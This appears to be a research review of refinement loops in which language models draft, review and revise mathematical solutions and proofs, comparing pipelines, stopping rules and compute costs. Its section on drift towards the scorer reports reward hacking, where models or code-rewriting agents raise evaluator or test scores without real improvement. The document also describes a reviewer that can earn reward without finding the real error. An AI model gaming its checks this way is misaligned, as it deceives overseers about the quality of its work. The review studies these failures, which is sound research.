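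The instruction to check the draft may have further lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy. On HMMT 2025, the model scored 58.6% without a draft, 42.3% with one wrong draft and no instruction to check it, and 20.5% with both. Its largest losses therefore partly reflect the prompt. Other models' scores changed much less when the instruction was included.

In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that even correct text can lower accuracy. When they gave reasoning models worked solutions to similar problems, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by roughly 6–16% with one example and by up to 35% with three. The models often treated the new problem as if it were the example and copied steps that did not apply. In contrast, correct draft solutions to the same problem generally raised accuracy in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

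### Partial remedies

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up a draft before the model uses it. In the first, the model revises the draft. In the second, the model writes a general strategy without seeing the draft, then uses that strategy to keep only the draft's correct and useful steps.

| Version | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No draft | 58.6 | 47.0 |
| One wrong draft | 42.3 | 26.7 |
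| Wrong draft, revised first | 62.2 | 33.3 |
| Wrong draft, filtered first | 45.8 | 43.7 |

*Accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B in percent. None of these versions tells the model to check the draft in its final attempt.*

Both methods helped, but neither worked best everywhere. Filtering was more reliable across models and tasks, probably because the strategy came from a fresh start. With Nemotron-32B on HMMT 2025, filtering raised accuracy to 92.0%, above the 80.4% the model reached without a draft. Both methods at least double the compute needed for an attempt, and the model can discard good steps or keep bad ones.

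As the other remedy, Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 40,000 examples with wrong drafts and 40,000 with correct ones. When a draft was wrong, the example showed the model rejecting it and starting again without referring to it. When the draft was correct, the example reused its answer.

Training raised accuracy when the model was given one wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025. Both trained scores are below the roughly 52% that the untrained model reached without a draft. The trained model also became worse at using correct drafts. In a loop, this could raise the damage rate and cancel some of the benefit.

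### Drift towards the scorer

Extra rounds can also raise a solution's score without making it better. Suppose a loop produces six equally good versions of a solution, and the scorer's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the six scores will be about 0.13 too high on average. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring version would therefore appear to have improved the solution over five rounds, even though its quality had not changed.

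A consistent bias does more harm because it also affects the feedback. If a scorer favours long explanations, its feedback will lead the refiner to add more detail, which will raise the score again. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without serving the score's purpose.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) tested repeated revision on essays. One language model was both writer and evaluator, with a different prompt for each role. In each round, the evaluator scored the essay and gave feedback, which the writer used to revise it. Human annotators scored the essays by the same criteria. The evaluator's scores diverged from the human scores as the rounds went on. The feedback in the writer's prompt was enough to cause this, without any training to raise the scores.

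Essays have no single right answer, so a biased evaluator has more influence over them than over mathematics problems. Code is a closer comparison to mathematics. An earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, included in *SpecBench* (2026), examined agents that repeatedly rewrite programs to improve their results on a test that takes little compute. In 73.8% of the runs on KernelBench, which involves speeding up code for graphics chips, the test score improved without a gain on the real task. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm design problems, the figure was 46.8%. Running a program is often the most reliable feedback a loop can get, but these results show that an incomplete test can still mislead it.

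The same problem occurs in mathematics, where some wrong solutions pass the checker. Zou and colleagues report that 75.4% of the AGPV solutions that passed the first check were right, compared with 62.6% of those that passed only after revision. The revised solutions came from harder problems, which probably explains part of the gap.

Repeated checking also gives a wrong solution more chances to pass. AGPV's first check passed 87 of the 393 wrong answers, or 22%. If every new wrong version had the same chance of passing, a wrong answer would pass within three checks on 53% of the problems the refiner never solved. Passing after several revisions is therefore weaker evidence that a solution is correct than passing the first time.

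### When to stop

A loop without an answer key needs another rule for when to stop. The table compares five such rules, including one that *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes for editing text.

| Stop when | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of rounds is over | The 2023 self-correction tests | Keeps revising right answers |
| The model decides it has finished | RefineBench's unguided version | Often stops with faults remaining |
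| Every check passes | AGPV | Never returns to a wrong solution that passes |
| The scores favour one answer | MAgICoRe | Mistakes a repeated error for confidence |
| The text stops changing | GPT-5.5 revising abstracts | A stable solution can be wrong |

The unguided models in RefineBench stopped on average between their third and fourth responses, although even the best model met every criterion on fewer than a third of the problems. Models that continued longer tended to have lower scores. Weaker models may have been slower to stop, so this doesn't show that continuing made their answers worse.

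Stopping when every check passes protects right answers much better. AGPV's first check passed 267 of the 287 initial answers that were right, so the refiner could damage only the other 20, and it damaged 5. The same rule also accepted 87 wrong answers without refinement. A stricter checker would catch more of those but send more right answers to the refiner. The best balance depends on the solver, because a strong solver produces more right answers that the refiner could damage.

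The rule based on changes in the text comes from an experiment in which GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times each. Wu and colleagues treat an abstract as stable when two revisions in a row each change less than 2% of the text and change its length by less than 3%. At temperature 0, the first revision changed 5.9% of the text on average and the last changed 0.03%. Every abstract became stable, usually within the first few revisions. At the default temperature, the size of the edits closely followed

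Δₜ = 0.0585e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

where Δₜ is the share of the text that changes after t rounds. Apart from the small constant at the end, each round's edits are about 60% smaller than the last.

This rule takes little compute and would prevent many pointless rounds. A Gemini model preferred the final version to the original for all ten abstracts it judged, so the text had improved before it became stable. But the judge was assessing the quality of the writing, and GPT-5.5 only had to preserve facts that were already in the text. In mathematics, a model may return the same wrong solution every time, such as one in which Terry spends $37.50 on yogurt. Another round is unlikely to change a stable solution, so if it still fails a check, that is a good reason to start afresh.

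Most loops also limit how much computation they use, and setting that limit in rounds can be misleading because a round uses far more tokens in some systems than in others. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a limit of 40,000 extra tokens per problem, AGPV reached 54.7% and Self-Refine 59.4%. At 90,000 tokens, AGPV led 65.9% to 61.8%, and at 700,000 it led 74.1% to 62.4%. AGPV used only about 89,000 tokens per problem on average, so the highest limit helped mainly with the minority of problems that needed much more.

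The two-rate model is still useful for choosing a limit on the number of rounds if its rates can vary from round to round. A developer can run the loop on problems with known answers and measure the repair and damage rates for each round. Another round is worth running only if it would repair more answers than it damages. For example, if 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and the next round would repair 5% of the wrong answers and damage 2% of the right ones, it would repair 10 answers and damage 16, so the loop should stop. The test problems have to resemble those the system will be used on, because an easier set would make the solver look more accurate and could change both rates.

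## How do the loops that write mathematical proofs work, and when do they stall?

Every attempted proof of a theorem ends with the statement to be proved, so there is no final answer to vote on. A reviewer has to read the argument, because two correct proofs may have no steps in common and a wrong proof can look much like a right one.

A PRM for proofs also can't be trained on completion labels like Math-Shepherd's, because proofs have no final answer to check and a reader would have to judge every completed one.

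Most proof-writing loops have replaced numeric step scores with written critiques that locate and explain each fault. They still score the proof as a whole, usually as 0, 0.5 or 1. The average score over many reviews determines which proofs to refine and when to stop.

Much of the evidence comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Contestants attempt six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours each.

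### A loop built from prompts

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used one model for every role and trained nothing. Their loop has six steps:

1. The solver writes a solution, under instructions to put rigour first and to report partial results if it can't finish.
2. The same model rereads its solution and improves it.
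3. The reviewer checks the solution step by step and writes a list of faults, called a bug report.
4. An optional second review deletes any reported faults that aren't real.
5. The refiner corrects the solution using the report, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The system accepts a solution that passes five separate reviews, and rejects one whose serious faults persist.

Step 2 exists because a single call doesn't allow enough thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call, and its first attempt nearly always used them all. Some of the loop's benefit therefore comes from extra thinking and would remain even if the reviews were poor.

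The reviewer sorts faults into two kinds. A critical error breaks the chain of reasoning, such as deducing A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. (With 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, that would give 2 > 4.) A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a proper argument, such as swapping a limit and an integral without showing that this is allowed. After a critical error, the reviewer skips everything that depends on it but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases of the proof. After a gap, it assumes the conclusion and reads on. One review can therefore report several faults, whereas a search for the first error reports only one.

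Huang and Yang say, without giving figures, that their reviewer seldom missed critical errors but sometimes flagged gaps that no mathematician would mind. Requiring five clean reviews makes it less likely that an occasional lapse will let an error through. If each review had an independent 30% chance of missing a certain error, all five would miss it only 0.2% of the time. Repeated reviews don't help if the model can't recognise the error at all.

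The loop solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had earlier let each model write 32 solutions and choose the best one. The chosen solutions scored 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok-4 and 38.1% for GPT-5.

Huang and Yang report their own result as about 85.7%, although five out of six problems is 83.3%. They don't explain the difference, but 85.7% is 36 points out of 42, which would mean full marks on five problems and one point on the sixth. Two of the baselines, 38.1% and 21.4%, also match whole numbers of points (16 and 9 out of 42). Huang and Yang offer the proofs as evidence and report no outside grades for them.

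The first Gemini runs also included hints to use induction on one problem and analytic geometry on another. Gemini later solved both without hints, but with more compute.

MathArena provided better evidence by running the published code on a 2025 competition for university students held after the code's release. The loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 contestants. Gemini alone scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd.

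The loop did not solve Problem 6 of IMO 2025 with any of the three models. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square bare in each row and column. Gemini found a way to do it with 4,048 tiles and tried to prove that fewer wouldn't work. It assumed that each tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the bare squares, but a tile can be to the left of one row's bare square and to the right of another's. The minimum is 2,112, so the proof could not have been repaired.

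### Training a reviewer to report real faults

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reviewer instead of relying on a prompt. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had experts score proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The reviewer writes an analysis of a proof and predicts its score. If s is the experts' score and s′ the prediction, the reward is

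R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where R_format is 1 if the review has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

A reviewer can earn this reward in full without finding the real error. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because one of its lemmas is false. A reviewer that gives it 0 but marks a valid step as the error still earns the full reward. In a loop, the refiner would then rewrite the valid step and leave the false lemma unchanged.

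Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with meta-verification, which is a review of the review. A meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the review, and scores whether the reported faults exist and justify the predicted score. They trained it on reviews that experts had graded, then multiplied its score into the reviewer's reward:

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

The average quality score of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. But the quality scores came from the meta-verifier, whose scores the reviewer had been trained to raise. Some of the gain could come from the reviewer learning what the meta-verifier scores highly, rather than writing better reviews, and expert grading would show how much.

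Because the solver tended to be lenient with its own proofs, Shao and colleagues also trained it to review them. It writes a proof followed by a self-review, and its reward is

R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z)

where R_Y is the reviewer's score for the proof. R_Z measures the self-review in the same way as before, by the accuracy of its score times the meta-verifier's score. The table shows what this rewards, assuming the right layout and a meta-verifier score of 1.

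| Proof | Score in the self-review | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor gaps | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor gaps | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatal error | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal error | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a failure earns something, while bluffing earns nothing. A solver that finds and fixes its own faults before finishing earns the most.

As the proofs improved, experts found their errors harder to spot, so in the last two training rounds the system labelled the proofs automatically. It reviewed each proof many times and had the meta-verifier check every complaint. Each proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed reviews had given it, or a 1 if the meta-verifier confirmed no complaints. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. But a proof also gets a 1 if every review misses its fault, and training on that label can lead the next reviewer to miss similar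 faults.

The trained model can refine a proof by rereading it with its self-review, making up to eight attempts in total. On 31 problems from the IMO's 2024 shortlist, the average quality of the final proofs rose substantially as the limit increased from one attempt to eight. Choosing the best of 32 runs by the model's own scores gave much better proofs than the average run. DeepSeek's own reviewer graded these proofs, so the results are better evidence that the loop satisfies that reviewer than that it would satisfy mathematicians.

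### Keeping a pool of proofs

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times. In each round, it takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight reviews, favouring reviews that found faults. It then writes one new proof for each proof-review pair, or 512 per round. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 of its reviews, or after 16 rounds.

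Even a correct proof can easily fail this test. If each review had an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, a correct proof would pass all 64 only about 4% of the time. The loop therefore has to revise a correct proof until reviews of it almost never raise false alarms.

Shao and colleagues report that expert graders found the system had solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems (83.3%). It again missed Problem 6. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. When the model didn't fully solve a problem, it usually stalled because it couldn't repair the real faults it had found in its own proof.

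Nvidia entered a similar system in IMO 2026. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, used three checkpoints of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model: the general release (GA), a version fine-tuned on examples of proofs and reviews (SFT), and a version trained by reinforcement learning (RL). The system had no internet access, tools or formal proof checker. For each problem, it works like this:

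1. Each checkpoint writes 128 proofs, using eight prompts that suggest different strategies, such as proving lemmas first or looking for counterexamples. This gives 384 proofs.
2. The SFT and RL checkpoints each review every proof eight times. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 reviews give it a score of 1.
3. If no proof passes, the system takes up to 16 of the highest-ranked proofs and adds up to eight critiques to each. Every checkpoint then writes four refinements of each proof, for up to 192 new proofs.
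4. The new proofs join the pool, and the system repeats steps 2 and 3 for up to eight rounds in total.
5. All three checkpoints grade the finalists from 0 to 7, and the system submits the proof with the highest average.

The official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than a gold medal required.

| Problem | Points | Round of the submitted proof | Tokens until that proof (millions) | Tokens in total (millions) |
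|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 218 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 227 | 318 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 106 | 641 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 20 | 231 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 36 | 253 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 312 | 650 |

*From Moshkov and colleagues.*

Three of the four full-mark proofs came from the first round, and refinement produced only the fourth, for Problem 2. The loop stalled on Problems 3 and 6. Within 100 minutes it had written everything it would submit, and it produced nothing better in the rest of the four and a half hours.

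Moshkov and colleagues let the search continue after the contest. In the eighth round, after 8 hours and 25 minutes, it found a better proof for Problem 6, but it never improved on Problem 3. Independent mathematicians, who did not have the official marking scheme, gave the new proof 4 points out of 7, three more than the submitted proof. The extra search used another 610 million tokens, nearly as many as the 707 million used for all six submitted proofs.

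### What further rounds add

A test on 30 other problems shows the effect of each round more clearly. The table gives the total score, out of 210, of the proofs that each version had accepted by the end of a round. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the proofs.

| After round | GA alone | RL alone | SFT alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 47 | 70 | 91 |
| 2 | 72 | 82 | 98 | 160 |
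| 3 | 93 | 109 | 112 | 167 |
| 4 | 114 | 137 | 126 | 167 |
| 6 | 142 | 151 | 147 | 167 |
| 8 | 145 | 152 | 147 | 167 |
| 8, plus the best unaccepted proofs | 162 | 180 | 165 | 188 |

*From Moshkov and colleagues.*

Run on its own, each checkpoint kept improving until about the sixth round, much longer than MAgICoRe or AGPV did. The full system used three times as many first attempts and levelled off after three rounds.

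Two features of the test exaggerate the late gains. A proof counts only once the reviewers accept it, so some of the increase may come from correct proofs that took several rounds to be accepted. Moshkov and colleagues also chose ten of the problems because GA had first solved them between rounds 3 and 8 of a trial run, which biases that column toward late progress.

They also tried to improve the refinement step, in separate experiments on problems that the first round had left unsolved. In one, the refiner received lessons drawn from all the earlier proofs of the same problem. This sped up the early rounds, but the loop ended with accepted proofs for 42 of 51 problems, compared with 44 for ordinary refinement. In another, the refiner combined the useful parts of four different proofs. After one round, this method and ordinary refinement each had accepted proofs for 22 of 47 problems, 21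 of them the same.

Moshkov and colleagues tested a filter that saves on reviews by judging each first-round proof three times instead of up to 64, and keeps only the best 32 for refinement. They applied it to problems that the full system had solved. In 44% of them, the filter would have discarded the proof that was later refined into the accepted one. Human reviewers checked 14 of those accepted proofs and found 13 fully correct. A proof that looks weak at first can therefore be a good starting point, which is a reason to keep a large pool.

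### Faults that every reviewer misses

Moshkov and colleagues used 300 proofs to test how strict the reviewers should be. They treated a proof as correct if the three outside models gave it full marks.

| Reviewers | Perfect scores needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| RL | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| SFT | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
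| RL and SFT | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| RL and SFT | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| RL and SFT | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

*From Moshkov and colleagues. The 300 proofs include an unusually large share of difficult cases.*

The rule used at the IMO, which required 16 perfect scores out of 16, rejected four out of five correct proofs. That many false alarms would do great damage in a loop that replaces each draft with its revision. Here the original proof stays in the pool, so a false alarm mainly wastes time. Accepting a wrong proof is worse because it ends the search.

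The low error rate depends on having two different reviewers. On its own, SFT accepted eight wrong proofs. RL's reviews rejected six of them, while GA's rejected only two.

The outside models gave full marks to 23 of the 25 proofs that passed all 16 reviews. Another proof lost a point for a formality. The last got 0 because it wrongly treated the columns of a grid as interchangeable, and a counterexample refutes its answer. Each of the three checkpoints had given this proof a perfect score eight times out of eight, so no way of combining those 24 scores would have caught the error. The outside models caught it, which suggests that this blind spot is specific to Nemotron and its descendants.

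Nemotron's reviewers and the outside models both overestimated the system's IMO score, at about 32 points compared with the official 30. The four solved problems account for 28 points, so the models gave the proofs for Problems 3 and 6 about four points in total, while the human graders gave them two. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the difference to a fault in model-based review itself. The gap is small, and neither proof had passed all 16 reviews. But reviewers from four companies overscored the same two problems, so adding more models to the panel might not have helped.

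These cases suggest that mixing checkpoints helps less with judging proofs than with writing them. Doubling RL's first attempts from 128 to 256 raised the outside models' total for the 30 problems from 135 to 139 points. Adding 64 attempts by SFT, for about the same number of tokens, raised it to 159. SFT solved problems that RL didn't, even though both checkpoints came from the same original model.

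### From contests to research

The reviewer's mistakes do more harm on research problems than on contest problems, because a research problem may have no solution that the loop can find, while a contest problem has a short solution that someone already knows.

Aletheia, a system from Google DeepMind, has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, which work as solver, reviewer and refiner. Each makes several calls to Gemini and can search the web. The loop ends when the verifier approves a proof or the attempts run out. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) separated the verifier from the generator because the model could see flaws in a finished proof that it had overlooked while writing it. They suggest that it misses these flaws because training may reward guessing, or because a long chain of thought may make a wrong conclusion look well supported.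 Rethlas gives its verifier a fresh context for the second reason.

Aletheia can also report that it has found no solution. It answered 29 of 30 IMO-level problems and scored 96% on those 29. It answered fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. Feng and colleagues expect many mathematicians to prefer fewer but more reliable answers, because checking a proof takes an expert's time.

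The system was much less reliable on open problems. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran it on 700 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The verifier approved 212 solutions, which human mathematicians then checked.

| Verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
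| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

More than two thirds of the solutions that people could grade were wrong. This test used a weaker version of Gemini than later ones, but the difficulty of the problems would explain much of the result. When almost every draft is wrong, most of the approved ones can be wrong even if the verifier rejects most wrong drafts. If Aletheia drafted a solution for every problem and the verifier approved every correct one, then it also approved 137 of about 625 wrong drafts, or 22%. With the same error rate on an exam where 80% of the drafts were right, only about 5% of the solutions it approved would be wrong.

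The 50 unintended readings are a different kind of failure. When a question was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to answer the easiest reading. A reviewer that accepts the same reading will find nothing wrong with the proof. Sometimes the database, or Erdős himself, had stated the problem incorrectly.

Of the 13 solutions to the intended problem, five pointed to an existing solution in the literature, and four others turned out to match such a solution. Only four seemed new, and two of those answered just part of the question. The experts thought none of the four was enough for a research paper by itself.

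Human reviewers didn't always agree either. Aletheia's first proof for problem 1051 appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without naming them. Four mathematicians accepted this step and a fifth rejected it, and they still disagreed after discussing it. Whether an argument is concise or has a justification gap is partly a matter of taste, so no reviewer can agree with every expert.

Aletheia did better in February 2026 on First Proof, the set of ten research-level problems that Sun later used to test step-level checking. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran it twice with newer versions of Gemini. Both runs returned proofs for the same six problems. Experts judged four of the proofs correct in one run and five in the other. The better proof for each problem was correct, although two of the seven experts who read the one for Problem 8 found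 it incomplete.

Three of the 12 proofs failed after Aletheia had approved them. One was based on a misreading of the problem, and another was inadequate. The third, for Problem 7, used a rule about the Euler characteristic (a number that describes a shape) without establishing the conditions the rule requires. A further automatic check had found the Problem 7 proof fixable, and Gemini revised it, but the flaw remained. The same check did catch a wrong proof for Problem 3.

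The other run solved Problem 7, which had appeared in a book as an open problem. It took about ten times as much computing as any earlier problem, partly because the proof needed more rounds to pass the verifier. Like Nemotron's late progress on Problem 6, this shows that a loop can look stuck for a long time and still succeed.

A stronger model can also end a stall. The January 2026 version of Gemini Deep Think, the model family behind Aletheia, solved the tiling problem from IMO 2025 with a simple prompt and a very large amount of compute. The problem had been public for six months by then, so Feng and colleagues don't claim that the model had never seen it.

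Even the newest models solve few open problems under a fixed budget. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models 68 open Erdős problems, chosen in advance for interest and difficulty, with $300 to spend on each. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. A computer checked every solution, which removed the risk of a reviewer approving a flawed proof.

### Letting a proof checker review the proof

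Lean can play the reviewer inside a loop as well. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic, so it can't overlook an invalid step. Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MAGENTA*, combined it with several language models:

1. A reasoner solves the problem in ordinary language and gives an answer.
2. A formaliser writes the problem and the answer as a statement in Lean.
3. A statement judge checks that the Lean statement means the same as the original. If it doesn't, the formaliser tries again.
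4. A prover writes a Lean proof, using the reasoner's solution as a plan.
5. Lean checks the proof. If it fails, an error judge decides whether the fault lies in the mathematics or only in the Lean code.
6. A fault in the code goes back to the prover, and a fault in the mathematics goes back to the reasoner.

Lean's error message shows where the proof failed, but not whether the fault is in the code or in the reasoning behind it. In one competition problem, the reasoner got π⁷ where the answer was π⁶. Rewriting the code could not have fixed the proof, because the statement was false. The error judge sent the problem back to the reasoner, which corrected the answer.

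Magenta, whose reasoner has only 7 billion parameters, proved all six problems from IMO 2026, including the two on which Nemotron had stalled. It needed an average of 5.7 corrections to the mathematics per problem. When Leang and colleagues replaced the feedback with 8 to 16 independent attempts, Lean accepted a proof for only one of the six.

The small reasoner relied on a 32-billion-parameter formaliser and a prover agent that could call Lean hundreds of times while writing a single proof. Its ordinary-language solutions were sometimes incomplete even when the Lean proofs were complete. Human graders read the ordinary-language kind, so the result isn't directly comparable with Nemotron's 30 points.

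Magenta's weak point is the Lean statement, because Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement but not that the statement matches the problem. Leang and colleagues tested this on 30 AIME 2026 problems with known answers. Without the statement judge, Magenta produced 11 verified proofs, five of which had wrong answers. With the judge, it produced 19, all with the right answer. Mismatches can't be found this way on problems that ask only for a proof, because there is no final answer to check.

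Statements from research papers are harder to translate into Lean. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that revises its Lean statements after both Lean and a language model check them. On 143 problems from theoretical computer science, almost all of its statements passed Lean's check, but only about 57–62% preserved the original meaning. The system did better on proofs, finishing three Lean proofs that OpenAI had left incomplete in its October 2026 collection of AI-written mathematics. One of these required about a hundred intermediate claims. Because Lean checks the proof, the errors a reviewer might miss are in the statement, which is usually much shorter and easier for a person to check.

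### Repairing a proof or abandoning it

In most of these loops, the refiner starts from an existing proof, which makes it hard to abandon a bad approach. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026), a research system from Google, chooses an approach as a separate step, comparing several strategies before it writes any proof. Reviewers called falsifiers try to refute each strategy, for example by looking for counterexamples. The system starts on a proof only when the main idea is stable and the remaining claims are precise enough to divide among sections.

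Each section then gets its own solver and reviewer, and a section that fails review is revised without changing the others. A final reviewer reads the whole proof, because sections that are sound individually may use a term inconsistently or leave out a case. If this reviewer finds a fault, the system either repairs the affected section or, when the strategy has failed, returns to comparing strategies. Using two Gemini models, the system proved 71.0% of the theorems in TCS-Bench, which come from research papers in theoretical computer science. That figure is for the whole system and doesn't measure how much the option of abandoning a strategy contributes.

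Momus, another system that Lin and colleagues describe, handles cases where the solver and reviewer are stuck on the same error. It gives the key claim from the stalled proof to fresh solvers, which try to prove both the claim and its opposite. In the tiling problem, the key claim was that every tile lies entirely on one side of the bare squares. To prove the opposite, a solver would only need to find one tile that does not lie entirely on one side.

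## Is a round of refinement worth more than the same compute spent on fresh attempts?

Refinement has beaten an equal number of fresh attempts on competition problems that a model rarely solves, but a simple vote among fresh attempts has done as well or better on grade-school problems and multiple-choice questions. Few experiments compare the two at equal compute, and the result can depend on how compute is measured.

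### What to count

In the earlier example, the problem is 200 tokens long, the solution 1,000 and the review 300. A fresh attempt uses 200 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. A round of refinement uses 2,700 input tokens and 1,300 output tokens, because the reviewer and the refiner both take the problem and the solution as input, and the refiner also takes the review.

| Measure | Fresh attempt | Round of refinement | Fresh attempts for the cost of a round |
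|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tokens written | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1.3 |
| Tokens read and written | 1,200 | 4,000 | 3.3 |

A loop that produces as many solutions as voting can therefore use over three times as many tokens. Reading a token takes less compute than writing one, so the real ratio is between those in the last two rows. Reward models add more compute because they must process every solution they score.

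Rounds also take longer, because each has to wait for the one before, while fresh attempts can run at the same time. Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, measure cost and waiting time separately:

B_total = Σ (tokens read + tokens written), over every call to the model

B_seq = Σ (tokens read + tokens written), over the calls that lead to the final answer

In the example above, a vote over 11 fresh attempts has a B_total of 13,200 tokens, the same as one solution and three rounds of refinement. But its B_seq is 1,200 tokens, compared with 13,200 for the loop.

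If a perfect checker could pick out any right answer, the comparison would be simple. Let *r* be the repair rate of a round, *c* the number of fresh attempts that cost the same, and *p* the chance that a fresh attempt solves a problem the first attempt got wrong. If the attempts are independent, the round is the better use of compute when

r > 1 − (1 − p)ᶜ

With *p* at 10% and *c* at 3.3, the repair rate has to exceed 29%.

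### MAgICoRe's sample count

Chen and colleagues report that MAgICoRe used an average of 55 solutions per problem in its first round, compared with 120 for self-consistency and best-of-k. Every problem starts with 40 solutions, and each hard problem gets 40 rewrites. If *h* is the share of hard problems, then 40 + 40h = 55, so the system refined about 37.5% of the problems.

This count leaves out the reviews, which averaged 15 per problem, one for each rewrite. If reviews were as long as solutions, the system would have written the equivalent of 70 solutions, or 58% of the baselines' 120. To stay under half, the reviews would have to average less than a third of the length of a solution. The count also leaves out the two reward models, which each score all 55 solutions, for a total of 110 scorings per problem. Best-of-120 needs 120 scorings, and self-consistency needs none.

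In the 2024 abstract, Chen and colleagues claim to use less than 50% of the samples, which is correct for one round. In the published version, they changed this to less than 50% of the compute, which the sample count doesn't establish. Further rounds require more samples. They put the maximum at 120 solutions for a problem that goes through three rounds, but 40 originals and three sets of 40 rewrites make 160.

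However, the baselines would probably not have caught up with more samples. On MATH, self-consistency stopped improving at around 40 solutions, and MAgICoRe, starting with only 15, did better than either baseline with 120. Chen and colleagues describe this as eight times fewer samples, but that leaves out the rewrites, which would bring MAgICoRe's count to as many as 30 after one round.

A vote weighted by reward scores would be a stronger baseline, since it came within two points of MAgICoRe on MATH. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the weighted vote could close that gap if given the compute that MAgICoRe uses for reviews and rewrites.

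### Debate against voting

Huang and colleagues ran one of the earliest comparisons at equal numbers of responses. They tested multi-agent debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a question, read each other's answers and respond again. Earlier work had compared debate with a vote over three responses, although two rounds of debate produce nine.

| Responses | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
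| 1 | 76.7 | – |
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

*Accuracy on GSM8K in percent, from Huang and colleagues.*

With nine responses each, voting solved about 69 more of the 1,319 problems than debate did. Comparing by number of responses favours debate, because it leaves out the compute agents use to read each other's answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate is mainly another way to reach agreement among samples, with the model doing the voting.

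A model that reviews its own answer does even worse. GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% on GSM8K after one round of self-correction, which takes three calls. A slightly older version of the model scored 82.5% when the three calls were used for a vote instead.

### AGPV's tokens

AGPV, which checks a solution's claims in order, used 89,230 tokens per problem on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, compared with 35,950 for Self-Refine. The breakdown by Zou and colleagues shows that the extra tokens were all input tokens.

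| Average per problem | Initial answer | Self-Refine | AGPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 1.9 | 6.0 | 14.7 |
| Tokens read | 2,970 | 23,770 | 80,330 |
| Tokens written | 3,540 | 12,180 | 8,900 |
| Minutes | 0.57 | 0.92 | 2.07 |
| Accuracy | 52.9% | 61.8% | 72.4% |

AGPV used 2.5 times as many tokens as Self-Refine in total, but wrote 27% fewer. If writing a token costs four times as much as reading one, AGPV cost about 1.6 times as much as Self-Refine. When both had the same combined budget for reading and writing, Self-Refine did better up to about 61,000 extra tokens per problem, and AGPV did better beyond that.

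Both of these methods refine, so the comparison doesn't show what fresh attempts would have achieved. AGPV used about as many tokens as 14 initial answers would. On this model, it corrected 42.5% of the wrong answers. By the formula above, 14 fresh attempts would do as well if each had only a 4% chance of success and a perfect checker picked the answer. Voting would usually fail to select a correct answer that rare.

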